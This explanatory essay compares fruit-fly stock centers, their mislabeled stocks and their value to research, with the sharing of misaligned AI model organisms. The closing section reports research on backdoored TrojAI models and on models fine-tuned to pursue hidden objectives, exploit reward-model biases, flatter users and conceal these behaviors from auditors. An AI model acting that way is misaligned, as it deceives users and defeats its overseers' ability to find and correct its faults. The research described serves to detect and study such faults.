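The Center relies on complaints to find faults, so it checks popular stocks far more thoroughly than rare ones. If a driver line goes to a hundred laboratories a year, any of them might notice a fault. A stock that nobody has ordered for five years could have lost its mutation in the first year. Since the managers tend to discard stocks with few orders, they probably throw out some faulty stocks without anyone knowing about the faults.

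Before the National Drosophila Species Stock Center moved to new managers, users of its more than 1,500 stocks said that the flies they received did not seem to be the ones they had ordered. An influential biologist who had given the center many flies complained of stock-keeping "disasters". A member of its oversight committee was so frustrated by the lack of checking that he wanted to resign. The existing managers, meanwhile, wanted to retire.

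Bloomington's flies are easier to keep because they are all one species and eat much the same food. The Species Stock Center now lists eleven food recipes, including ingredients such as cactus powder and instant mashed potato, and some of its species stop laying eggs when the weather changes. Neither center could find every fault before shipping, but Bloomington had the advantage of staff whose job was to check whether users' complaints were correct.

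### DNA tests for wild-type lines

Test crosses work best when a stock has visible markers, which wild-type lines lack. In January 2026, Ghasemi Shiran, Bailey and colleagues offered a cheap alternative in *Efficient RFLP-based Protocol for Routine Authentication of Drosophila*. They say that stock centers give advice on keeping out mites and mold but no standard procedure against genetic contamination, and that sequencing every line regularly would be slow and expensive.

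Their method uses an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC. At some places in the genome, some lines have this sequence and others differ by one letter, which stops the enzyme from cutting. The researchers searched the published genomes of the Genetic Reference Panel for such places. To test a fly, they copy a short piece of DNA around one of these places many times, add the enzyme and separate the fragments by length on a gel. At their first marker, for example, the uncut piece is 433 letters long, and cutting it gives pieces of 183 and 250.

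Each marker has two possible results, so *k* markers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> lines. Three markers can distinguish only eight, so the laboratory needed at least four for the ten Bloomington lines it was using.

| Line | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | cut | cut | not cut | not needed |
| 57 | cut | cut | cut | not needed |
| 217 | cut | not cut | cut | cut |
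| 357 | cut | not cut | not cut | not needed |
| 391 | cut | not cut | cut | not cut |
| 399 | not cut | cut | cut | cut |
| 437 | not cut | cut | not cut | not needed |
| 491 | not cut | cut | cut | not cut |
| 508 | not cut | not cut | not cut | not needed |
| 810 | not cut | not cut | cut | not needed |

The first three markers don't distinguish line 217 from line 391, or line 399 from line 491, but the fourth distinguishes the lines in each pair. Eight markers could in principle distinguish all 205 lines of the panel.

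The team tested at least six flies from each line, and the results at every marker matched what the published genomes predicted. They stopped using males after early tests gave inconsistent results, probably because a male's smaller body yields less DNA. When they tried the approach on another species, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, one of the first markers failed because the expected DNA difference was absent, so they chose another. The laboratory now repeats the test every four to six weeks with two females per line.

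Testing two flies is a good way to catch a swapped label, because every fly in the vial is then wrong, but it often misses early contamination. If one fly in ten is a contaminant, both sampled flies will be from the correct line 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A contaminant can also match the expected pattern by chance, and checking four places in the genome can't detect new mutations elsewhere. Most of the Center's stocks are valued for a particular insertion or mutation, so a test would have to check for that feature directly.

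All ten of the Bloomington lines tested matched their labels, which is reassuring but weak evidence about the rest. Even if a quarter of the Center's stocks were mislabeled, ten randomly chosen stocks would all be correct about 6% of the time. The laboratory also chose lines it was already using, from a well-studied panel.

Nobody knows what share of the Center's stocks don't match their labels. Complaints can't be used to work it out, because their number also depends on how often people order a stock, check it and report problems. Testing a random sample would give an estimate. If the true share were about 5%, a sample of 400 stocks would usually give an estimate within two percentage points of it. But diagnosing 400 stocks by crosses that take several weeks each would be a very large job for three or four scientists who also have complaints to deal with. The Center would need money for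 this, and users who pay per stock have no particular reason to provide it.

### Freezing

Freezing embryos would stop a stock from changing, because frozen embryos don't reproduce. The Center's care guide suggests freezing genotypes that tend to break down or pick up other mutations, especially when the trait is invisible and slow to select for. It also suggests freezing collections of hundreds of stocks that must last for years without being used. For routine stock keeping, it recommends live flies over frozen embryos. The freezing methods it cites date from 1989 and 1993.

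Zhan and colleagues published a newer method in 2021, in the *Nature Communications* paper *Cryopreservation method for Drosophila melanogaster embryos*. A fly embryo has a waxy layer under its shell that keeps antifreeze out. The team makes that layer permeable, soaks the embryos in antifreeze and plunges them into liquid nitrogen, so that the water inside turns to glass before ice crystals can form. Rewarming has to be just as fast. In most of the 25 strains they tested, more than half of the embryos hatched and more than a quarter of those larvae became adults. That is at least one adult for every eight embryos, easily enough to restart a stock, since a female lays hundreds of eggs.

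Freezing would save only a limited amount in a collection run as a library. Staff would have to thaw a frozen stock and breed it up before sending it to anyone, so popular stocks would stay in vials. The best candidates for freezing are the rarely ordered stocks that the managers now discard. Freezing would remove most of the cost of keeping them, and that cost was the main reason for not running the Center as an archive. The Center would still have to confirm that each stock was correct before freezing it, and users have checked these stocks least because they rarely order them. The size of the Center's staff in 2024, three years after the paper, shows that it was still feeding most of its stocks rather than freezing them.

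## What a central distributor adds to exchange between laboratories

Fly laboratories continued to mail one another flies after the Center opened. Many keep hundreds or thousands of their own stocks and share them for free, while Bloomington charges for orders. In *Fruit fly central* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), a geneticist who worked with flies for more than forty years writes that much of his work would have been impossible without the Center's strains. He may well be right, though he can't know what his colleagues would have sent him if the Center had not existed.

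### Asking a colleague or ordering from the Center

A researcher who wants a stock from another laboratory has to find out who has it now. The paper that first described the flies names the laboratory that made them, but that paper may be fifteen years old and the stock may have died out since. The Center's catalogue lists its current stocks.

A customer can also get many stocks in one box. According to Bilder and Irvine's figures, the Center made 13,500 shipments in 2016, averaging about 16 stocks each. If those 16 stocks came from 16 laboratories, the customer would have to write 16 emails and, if the laboratories were abroad, clear customs 16 times. Each parcel could also bring in mites. Jung and colleagues name new stocks from other facilities as the most common risk.

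The donor saves even more work, because they send the line to the Center only once. Otherwise, the maker of a popular driver line has to keep it healthy, breed and pack a spare vial for each request, and answer questions about the line. A hundred requests a year means about two parcels a week.

Donors can also refuse requests. The economists Furman and Stern (2010) point out in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* that scientists may be reluctant to share materials with people whose experiments could undermine the original result. With a public collection, donors no longer decide who receives the material, which matters most to a new laboratory that knows nobody in the field. One drawback is that donors learn nothing from an order to the Center, whereas in Morgan's day they heard what experiments the recipients planned.

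When a laboratory closes, somebody has to take over its flies within weeks or they die. While the laboratory is open, it can pay a service to help protect its lines. The University of Cambridge Fly Facility's Stock-Keeping Service does this for UK groups. It keeps each stock in two tubes at 18 °C and moves the flies to fresh food about ten times a year, compared with 26 times at Bloomington. Other researchers would still have to ask the owner for the flies, and the protection lasts only while the owner pays.

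A collection that outlives its donors is most valuable for materials whose use nobody yet knows. Furman and Stern give the example of *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium discovered in Yellowstone's hot springs in the late 1960s. It went into the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the largest public collection of cells and microbes, although nobody saw a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, which won him a Nobel Prize.

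The Center also gives researchers a common reference copy. Two laboratories that get a strain from different colleagues may have flies whose ancestors have bred separately for decades. If both order the same stock number in the same month, their flies start out nearly alike, and either can order again when its copy drifts. The number also links the flies to a public record, whereas a colleague's vial comes with a private label and whatever history the colleague remembers.

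### Drososhare, 2017 to 2018

Two of these functions, finding stocks and keeping their records in order, do not require a central collection of flies. In August 2017 a group in Berlin announced Drososhare, a website that called itself "The Distributed Drosophila Stock Center" but kept no stocks. Laboratories would send in their stock lists, and other laboratories could then ask them for flies. Drososhare charged $2 a stock to correct the names on a list and offered to connect the corrected entries to FlyBase for free. According to SciCrunch's *Drososhare*, the site also used FlyBase to search for synonyms.

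Drososhare planned to reward donors for their work with bonus points, called drosocoins, which a laboratory would earn each time it shared flies and could spend on its own requests. Morgan's group had expected recipients to return the favor someday, and the coins would have been a way to count such favors. But a coin would have been useful only if other laboratories offered flies that its owner wanted.

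Drososhare had closed by November 2018, partly because it had trouble recruiting participants. A laboratory with 1,000 stocks would have paid $2,000 for corrected names before it received any flies. The editors of *Drosophila Information Service* could withhold their newsletter from laboratories that did not take part, but Drososhare had no such leverage, because FlyBase was free to read and anyone could order from Bloomington.

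People at the stock centers doubted that Drososhare could standardize the lists well enough. They also worried that laboratories would pass on flies they had bought from a center, which would cost the center income. This second worry was self-interested, but the lost income would affect customers too. A sharing site would be best at supplying stocks that many laboratories already have, and the fees from these popular stocks pay for the rare ones. If sending a sample costs Bloomington a little under half the average fee, each lost order costs it a little over half a fee. Drososhare closed before anyone could find out how many orders it would have taken from the centers.

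### Materials that moved to a public collection

Measuring how much a collection adds to research is hard because curators choose good material. In Furman and Stern's sample, articles whose materials ended up at ATCC received over 220% more citations than similar articles, but many would have attracted attention anyway.

Furman and Stern therefore looked at materials that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to their quality. ATCC took over three cancer research collections. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs in the early 1980s because of funding problems, and the third began moving in 1994, after its keeper, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a job in Texas. All three were already open to researchers, without patents or contracts.

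The economists identified 108 articles that described these materials. They paired each with a control, usually the most similar article in the same journal and year, and counted citations up to 2001. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2011.

Citations to most articles fall with age, so the method compares the fall in each group. Suppose an article received 8 citations a year before its material moved and 6 a year afterward, while its control went from 8 to 3. The first article kept 6/8 of its citations and the control kept 3/8, so the move doubled the citations that the first would otherwise have received. The statistical model makes this comparison for all the articles at once:

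expected citations in a year = exp(*a* + *y* + *g* + *ψD*)

Here *a* is the article's usual level, *y* is the effect of the calendar year and *g* is the effect of the article's age. *D* is 1 after the material has moved and 0 before. The boost from the move is e<sup>*ψ*</sup> − 1. A separate term covers the year of the move and the years on either side, because news of a transfer could spread early and ATCC took up to two years to make some materials available.

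| Comparison | Rise in citations after the move |
|---|---|
| Pairs of similar articles | over 70% |
| Each article against its own earlier record | 125% |
| The same, but letting the moved articles age at a different rate | 68% |

The boost was between 57% and 135% across all versions of the analysis. It grew from about 40% soon after the move to over 125% ten years later.

Two checks support the result. Citations showed no clear upward trend before the move, although they rose slightly two or three years ahead of it. Citations to the same scientists' other papers also rose, so researchers had not simply switched from citing those.

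The move also raised the number of institutions citing an article for the first time in a given year by 98%, which is good evidence that public collections help outsiders. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the boost was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. That fits the idea that a checked copy reassures readers most when the journal is little known, but the difference is only marginally significant.

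Furman and Stern also estimated the cost of the extra citations, assuming that adding a material to the collection costs $10,000 and that research grants at a leading biology department cost $2,887 per citation. An article from such a department would receive 24.6 citations in five years, so a 68% boost adds 16.7 more, at about $600 each. The advantage over grants ranges from nearly threefold for an ordinary article to about twelvefold for those in the sample. MIT News mentions only a tenfold advantage. The comparison leaves out the price users paid for the materials, which averaged $223.

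Collections have since used the study to attract donors. The Fungal Genetics Stock Center's *Deposit Policies* tells them that materials in a public collection can have up to 2.5 times as many citations as similar materials in private hands. The study's highest estimate is 2.35 times, and a donor could reasonably expect much less.

### Whether the result applies to flies

The effect probably runs in the same direction for flies, but its size probably differs. Cancer researchers had a particular reason to want certified material, because a cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of the lines they used in the 1970s. Fly geneticists had also been sharing stocks freely for decades, so a public center had less secrecy to overcome. Nearly all the materials in the study moved in the early 1980s, before researchers could find one another online.

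However, the materials came from organized collections that were already supplying other laboratories. Moving a stock to a center could make a bigger difference if the stock comes from a laboratory that answers requests only when somebody has time.

Keeping a fly stock at Bloomington costs $60 a year, and grants cost $2,887 per citation. A stock would therefore yield as many citations per dollar as a grant if having it at the Center led to one extra citation every 48 years. Most stocks that researchers order regularly should do at least that well.

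The direct evidence for flies is much weaker. Oliveira, Anhezini and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting life sciences research in Brazil*, counted *Drosophila* papers worldwide. The yearly total grew by about 36 papers a year from 1960 to 1986 and by about 191 a year from 1987 to 2003. They connect the faster growth to the rise in Bloomington's shipments, and both yearly papers and shipments leveled off in the 2010s.

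But the Center can't have caused the change in 1987. It opened with stocks that Caltech had already been sending out for free, so researchers gained hardly any new access that year. Later, more papers probably led to more shipments and vice versa, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest, and new techniques such as GAL4/UAS would have increased both.

### If Bloomington failed

A fire, a disease or a sudden loss of money at Bloomington would affect almost every fly laboratory. The Center's income is more varied than FlyBase's, but its flies are all in one town. Jung and colleagues list other centers that could replace some of them:

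| Center | Stocks | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | over 37,000 | RNAi and CRISPR lines |
| Kyoto | over 25,000 | balancers, RNAi, GAL4/UAS |
| National Institute of Genetics, Japan | over 18,000 | RNAi, gene knockouts, CRISPR |
| Tsinghua University, Beijing | over 8,000 | RNAi, CRISPR, GAL4/UAS |
| Gwangju, South Korea | over 7,800 | balancers, GAL4/UAS, lines for overactivating genes |

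Together the five hold about 96,000 stocks, slightly more than Bloomington. But they are much less of a backup than this suggests, because each center keeps a distinct collection as well as local copies of popular stocks, according to Bilder and Irvine. A researcher who lost access to Bloomington could get common balancers from Kyoto, or a different RNAi line for the same gene from Vienna, but many mutants and split-GAL4 lines would be harder to replace.

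Former customers would be another source, since many must still have some of the Center's flies. Recovering those flies would require a list like the one Drososhare tried to build, and would not bring back stocks that nobody had ordered.

A second full copy in another city would cover those as well. Keeping one tube of each of the 93,000 stocks, with ten transfers a year as at the Cambridge facility, would take 930,000 vials a year, about a fifth of what Bloomington now needs. The Cambridge facility warns that stocks kept in a single tube are easier to lose, but the copy would only have to survive until somebody could restock Bloomington from it.

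### The case for a Brazilian center

A backup would not help laboratories that have trouble getting flies from Bloomington. Flies can survive in a shipping vial for about two weeks, but Oliveira and colleagues report that boxes sent by ordinary mail often take 30 to 60 days to reach Brazilian laboratories. The boxes wait for customs approval, sometimes in very hot or cold warehouses, and the flies often arrive dead. Getting the import documents can take up to 90 days, and a legal order takes at least three months.

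The Center now offers flat-rate courier delivery, which solves the problem of flies dying in transit but costs over $60 a shipment. Ten stocks at $20 each would cost just over $260 with shipping, about a seventh of the $1,840 maximum that some Brazilian federal grants pay per year. São Paulo's state research foundation helps its grantees with imports, but this is worthwhile only for orders of at least $1,000, or 40 to 65 stocks. Brazilian laboratories therefore can't easily order a few stocks to try out an idea.

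Direct exchange between laboratories doesn't avoid customs fees. When a researcher in Japan gave the Brazilian group a single fly line and paid the courier, Brazilian customs still charged about $170.

Oliveira and colleagues propose a local branch of the large centers in Brazil. Once every one or two years, it would import the stocks that Brazilian researchers had requested. It would keep them permanently, sell them cheaply and pay the original center a royalty. Universities and funding agencies would pay most of the costs at first. The large centers might object to losing sales, but they sell very little to Brazil now. The Vienna center has sent only three shipments there since 2007.

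The argument about access is strong, but the claim that a local center would greatly expand Brazilian fly research is less certain. Brazil publishes about 5 fly papers for every 100 mouse papers, compared with about 9 in the United States and Germany, even though flies are cheaper. High shipping costs may explain part of the gap. But a third to a half of Brazilian fly papers are about evolution or population genetics, and Brazil has a long tradition of studying its own wild flies, which researchers don't need to import.

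A small center would also struggle to support itself. Bloomington breaks even at six orders per stock each year. At that rate, a center with 1,000 stocks would need 6,000 orders a year, about as many as 55 average active customers place at Bloomington. Exports to neighboring countries might not make up the shortfall, because Brazil interprets the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, very broadly and might apply it to flies bred in the country.

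Changing the customs rules might achieve much of what a central distributor would, for less money. Two recent notices from the agriculture ministry exempt insects of no veterinary importance from import paperwork. Oliveira and colleagues know of only one fly shipment that has used the exemption, and it got through after a delay. But according to another government page, a veterinarian must still certify that the insects are in good health.

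### When everyone has the same faulty copy

A mislabeled stock at Bloomington goes to everyone who orders it, as happened with the abnormal Canton-S flies. Suppose 5% of all copies of stocks are wrong. If two laboratories have independent copies, both copies are wrong 0.25% of the time. Exactly one is wrong 9.5% of the time, and the laboratories may then get different results, which somebody may investigate. If both order the same stock from Bloomington, both copies are wrong 5% of the time, and their results agree. The average number of laboratories with bad flies is the same in both cases, but a shared mistake is harder to notice.

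Copies passed between laboratories are not really independent either, because they may all descend from one mislabeled vial. Furman and Stern add that when material becomes contaminated during informal exchange, it is hard to establish who was responsible. If a Bloomington stock is faulty, its stock number shows which papers used it, and the order records show who bought it. Researchers can also repeat an important experiment with a second, separately made stock, as is already common with RNAi lines.

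### What stays outside the collection

The Center's managers strongly influence which flies are easy to get. Furman and Stern divided the articles into four groups by their citation counts before the move. The two middle groups gained significantly more than the most-cited group, which suggests that a collection that took only the most popular materials would miss some of those it could help most.

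The managers can't prevent a laboratory from sharing a stock that the Center declines or discards. They also depend on donors for stocks, and Bilder and Irvine note that not all useful mutants are in public centers. Laboratories often send new lines directly to each other before the Center has them, and some lines are so specialized that only a few people will ever want them.

Direct exchange is also common for materials that are hard to copy. Individual laboratories hand out polyclonal antibodies, which detect particular fly proteins but come in batches that eventually run out. Cells in culture can keep producing monoclonal antibodies, so a public bank distributes about 250 of these for flies.

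Direct exchange remains especially important in ecology and evolutionary biology. Researchers in these fields use hundreds of *Drosophila* species, each with few potential users. They often need flies from a particular place, so they catch their own or ask somebody who has been there. The National Drosophila Species Stock Center covers part of this demand. Jung and colleagues also list a separate species exchange, which researchers contact by email and which has over 100 stocks.

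## How misaligned AI models have been shared, 2020 to 2026

AI safety researchers exchange files, which are easier to keep and send than live flies. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train the model by repeatedly comparing its output with examples and slightly adjusting the parameters. A checkpoint is a file of the parameters saved at one point in training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Every copy is exact, so a checkpoint doesn't drift as a fly stock does.

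Few groups can afford to train a capable model from scratch. Most take a base model that a company or institute has published and train it further on a few thousand examples of the behavior they want, which is called fine-tuning. If the behavior is bad, such as lying about a goal, the result is a misaligned model organism. In biology, a "model organism" is a species, like the fruit fly, that stands in for others. The AI models stand in for future systems that might become misaligned unintentionally.

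Fine-tuning can leave the base model's parameters alone and store the changes separately, in an adapter. The usual method writes each changed table of parameters as

*W* = *W*₀ + *sBA*

where *W*₀ is the base model's table, *B* and *A* are two thin tables that the researchers train, and *s* is a scaling number. If *W*₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. If *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, the two together hold about one million, a sixty-fourth as many. Adapters are therefore cheap to store and send, but each one works only with its own base model, much as a UAS line does nothing without a driver.

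### TrojAI

The US government was the first large supplier of deliberately corrupted models. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program, and work began in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. For example, a model might read traffic signs correctly except when a sign has a red polygon stuck on it. IARPA expected agencies to get models from outside suppliers without seeing the training process, so it paid research teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tested the detectors.

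According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI program made 19,264 models in 27 sets, about half of them with trojans. It published part of each set for training detectors, 8,770 models in total, and kept the other 10,494 sealed. Each team uploaded its detector as a single software file, and NIST ran it on the sealed models, on a machine with no internet connection, and posted the score publicly online. Sealing was worthwhile because detectors easily overfit to the peculiarities of the models they had trained on.

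The study *Cassandra* (2020) used the first two public sets, of 200 and 1,000 traffic-sign models. It reports separate figures for the corrupted and clean halves, so researchers could tell which models were corrupted. The corrupted models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images.

"Clean" meant only that nobody had planted a trojan. Detectors repeatedly flagged clean models by mistake, partly because ordinary training can leave a model with shortcuts that work like triggers, such as labeling an image "cow" because it contains grass. Fly researchers were similarly surprised by the eyes of Canton-S flies.

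A corrupted model also had to pass a test before it went into a set. For a 2023 set of question-answering models, the model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on ordinary questions, and its trojan had to score above 0.75 on questions with the trigger. For a 2024 set of language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The program had another 28,235 models that missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus.

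The program's testers later ran existing detectors on some of the rejects, models whose trojans worked less reliably. On the question-answering models, the detectors did almost as well as before. On the language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the official test set, but at least one of them did no better than guessing on the rejects. The language-model rejects included only twelve corrupted models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result still suggests that a collection limited to models with reliable trojans can make a detector look better than it is.

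TrojAI has limits as a precedent. Most of its trojans made a model mislabel something, a much simpler behavior than deceiving users. Only 194 of the models, about 1%, were in the language-model sets, though these took up a quarter of the storage. Reese and colleagues also write that they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers.

### Emergent misalignment and a hidden objective

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, proposed in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that researchers deliberately build small examples of the failures they feared most, such as models that trick the people overseeing them. They argued that researchers had hardly any experimental evidence about such failures. A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, judged that the approach had been very fruitful. Another reader doubted that the early, simple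 versions would show much about how misalignment develops outside the laboratory.

Some later work studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. Turner and colleagues made a set of such models for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and other groups could use them directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues used six of them in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Three were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. ("8B" means 8 billion parameters.) For each base model, one version was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports.

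Models trained on these three subjects misbehave often enough to study. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a medical, a finance and a sports model on 168 questions from outside the training subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Borrowers have to check a model's misalignment rate themselves. Before doing any training of its own, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran a published model through its whole testing procedure. The plan, set in advance, was to stop if the model gave misaligned answers less than 15% of the time, because the test would then have been too insensitive to show a large improvement. Fly laboratories do much the same when they inspect a new stock, but this study also had a written pass mark.

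Anthropic's best-known misaligned model of 2025 had a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams can do this exercise only once, because afterward they know the answer, so a later Anthropic study gave the same model to AI agents, which could start afresh each time.

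In 2025, Sheshadri and others built a similar model from an open one, Llama 3.3 70B, also with an objective of exploiting reward-model biases. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested this model and the unmodified Llama with 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training, and concluded that both were unreliable at describing themselves. A lie detector calibrated on this model's own account of itself could therefore fail even if the method was sound. Borrowers need to know about this unreliability, which they could not learn from the name of the planted objective.

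### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattering users, inventing citations, and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behavior in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behavior, or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved this way.

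Many of these models confessed when asked, which would make them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its faults. The team therefore rewrote the confessions to remove the admission and trained the models on the rewritten answers. It used two training methods, one of which also penalized the original confessions. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

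The team released the models with their training data, the software that made them and the tools for testing them, along with versions of each on a smaller base, Qwen 3 14B. The paper describes each behavior and reports how often the model showed it across 50 test scenarios, how often the untrained base did, and how often the model confessed. Fly donors usually send much less with a vial.

The team trained the models to play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4, the subject of the invented documents, and tests them with a standing instruction that gives them this name. The instruction is in the record, but a borrower could easily miss it, and without it a model may not show the behavior.

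Planted behaviors are also harder to find in some of the models than in others. An AI investigator found the behavior in 51.3% of attempts, averaged over its tools, when the model had learned it from documents and had the gentler training against confession. When the model had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training, the investigator succeeded in 22.2%. Two laboratories with different versions of "the flattery model" could therefore get very different results from the same tool, even if neither made a mistake.

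### When a borrower's test disagrees

The clearest test of how these models perform when other researchers use them comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their new method for finding a hidden behavior is to fine-tune a small, randomly chosen share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of the behavior, and see whether the model learns it faster than a comparison model does. They needed models that definitely had their hidden behaviors, so they screened 13 of the Qwen versions against preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its behavior in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts. It also had to do so more often than plain Qwen, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

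Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed were those for flattery, deferring to users, self-promotion, loyalty to Russia, planting messages in training data, and writing reward functions that an AI could cheat.

That doesn't prove the six models are faulty. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only whether the models showed their behaviors more strongly than the base model. Kane and colleagues used different prompts, a different AI judge and a much stricter threshold. A model could also fail the second criterion because plain Qwen already behaved the same way, which is plausible for flattery. Even so, anyone who relied on all 13 labels would have included six models that another laboratory couldn't confirm by its own standard.

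The new method worked on all seven models that passed the screening. As with TrojAI, the screening made the test cleaner but excluded weak and ambiguous cases, where a new method is most likely to fail. Kane and colleagues list which models passed and which failed in an appendix, which helps only the borrowers who read it.

Loading the files can also introduce differences. To fit a model onto a smaller computer, people often store its parameters with fewer digits, which changes nearly all of them slightly. An adapter's scaling number *s* is a setting, so two groups could load the same adapter at different strengths. Either change might not affect a behavior that appears in most answers but remove one that appears rarely, and only repeating the behavior test on the model as loaded would show this. If the publisher withdraws a base model and nobody has kept a copy, every adapter made for it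 becomes useless.

### Traces of narrow training

A model can behave exactly as its label describes and still be a poor stand-in for a naturally misaligned one. Minder and colleagues showed this with 33 models. They trained 20 to believe false facts and took the other 13 from three other groups. Those 13 were the six emergent-misalignment models, six models trained to hide a secret word, and one that had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The cat model was the only openly available one of its kind that reliably showed its intended preference.

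Their method compares a fine-tuned model with its base on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the numbers inside a middle layer, called activations, for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over all the passages.
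3. Translate the average difference into words with standard tools, or add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing and read what comes out.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens identified from the average difference on random text were related to the training subject, which suggests that the fine-tuning affected more than the planted behavior. For the model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about doubling your returns.

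An AI agent given this information and allowed five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information, allowed 50 questions, did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. Every training example shares a subject, so a model can improve its score by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the difference, the models did worse on their own training data, and two of the three they tested did better on unrelated text. A tool that finds the hidden behavior in such a model may only be detecting narrow training. If so, it would fail on a model that had picked up the same behavior gradually, among millions of other examples.

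Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. But some models, particularly a small version of Llama, then learned the false facts less well.

### Same behavior, different recipe

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., July 2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behavior is the same. The researchers used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each quirk they trained seven versions of two small base models, adjusting the training until nearly all versions showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version.

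The versions still differed greatly in how easily standard tools could find the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. One method made the quirk fairly consistently hard to find. It worked the quirk into the original training data of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose complete training data is public, and then repeated a late stage of the training. Shuffling the order of the training examples hardly changed the results for the one quirk on which the team tried it, which suggests that the differences come from the training method rather than chance.

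The team also made 96 models by distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. A tool that translates activations into plain language identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in distilled models and 41.1% of the time in models trained directly.

These models have only about a billion parameters and their subject, submarine trivia, is harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models with dangerous behaviors. The warning about comparisons probably does carry over. If one paper tests its tool on a model trained on documents and another tests its tool on a distilled model, we may learn little about the tools by comparing their scores.

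In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that the behavior was similarly sensitive, depending heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of that apparent recovery vanished when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. So a group that rebuilds a model from a published description can easily end up with a different model, and a copy of the original checkpoint is much safer for repeating an experiment.

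In October 2026, *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace) reviewed what 11 earlier studies had measured about their models. All 11 reported how often the planted behavior appeared. Four tested general knowledge, and none fully tested whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. The review is slightly unfair to AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues did check whether their training had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

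Wang and colleagues then tested 80 released models from a suite called Pando, built on Google's Gemma 2 2B, which make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. The models scored 86% as well as their base model in conversation and 47% on a measure of how closely their reasoning resembled the base model's. Some had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reason when asked for one, which hinders investigators who start by asking questions. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of the damage.

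The same team made a new set of models from Llama 3.1 8B with three biases in medical reasoning. One bias is to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. To keep the models close to their base, the researchers reduced the scaling number *s* after training. At 80% of full strength, one model gave the biased answer as often as before, and its other abilities had moved back toward normal.

Researchers disagree about whether to mix unrelated data into training, as Minder and colleagues recommend. Szablewski and colleagues compared models with and without unrelated data eight times. The added data made the quirk harder to find in two comparisons, easier to find in two, and made no real difference in the other four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data, because it made the models' reasoning look less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also had little to gain from it, because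 their medical models had almost no trace to remove. The best recipe probably depends on the behavior, so a shared model needs a record of how its makers trained it.

The main public sets and their known borrowers are:

| Set | Base model | Models released | Reused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, from 2020 | many kinds | 8,770 in public training sets | *Cassandra* |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | at least 6 | Minder and colleagues |
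| AuditBench, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 14B | 56, plus Qwen versions | Kane and colleagues |
| Pando, 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | at least 80 | Wang and colleagues |
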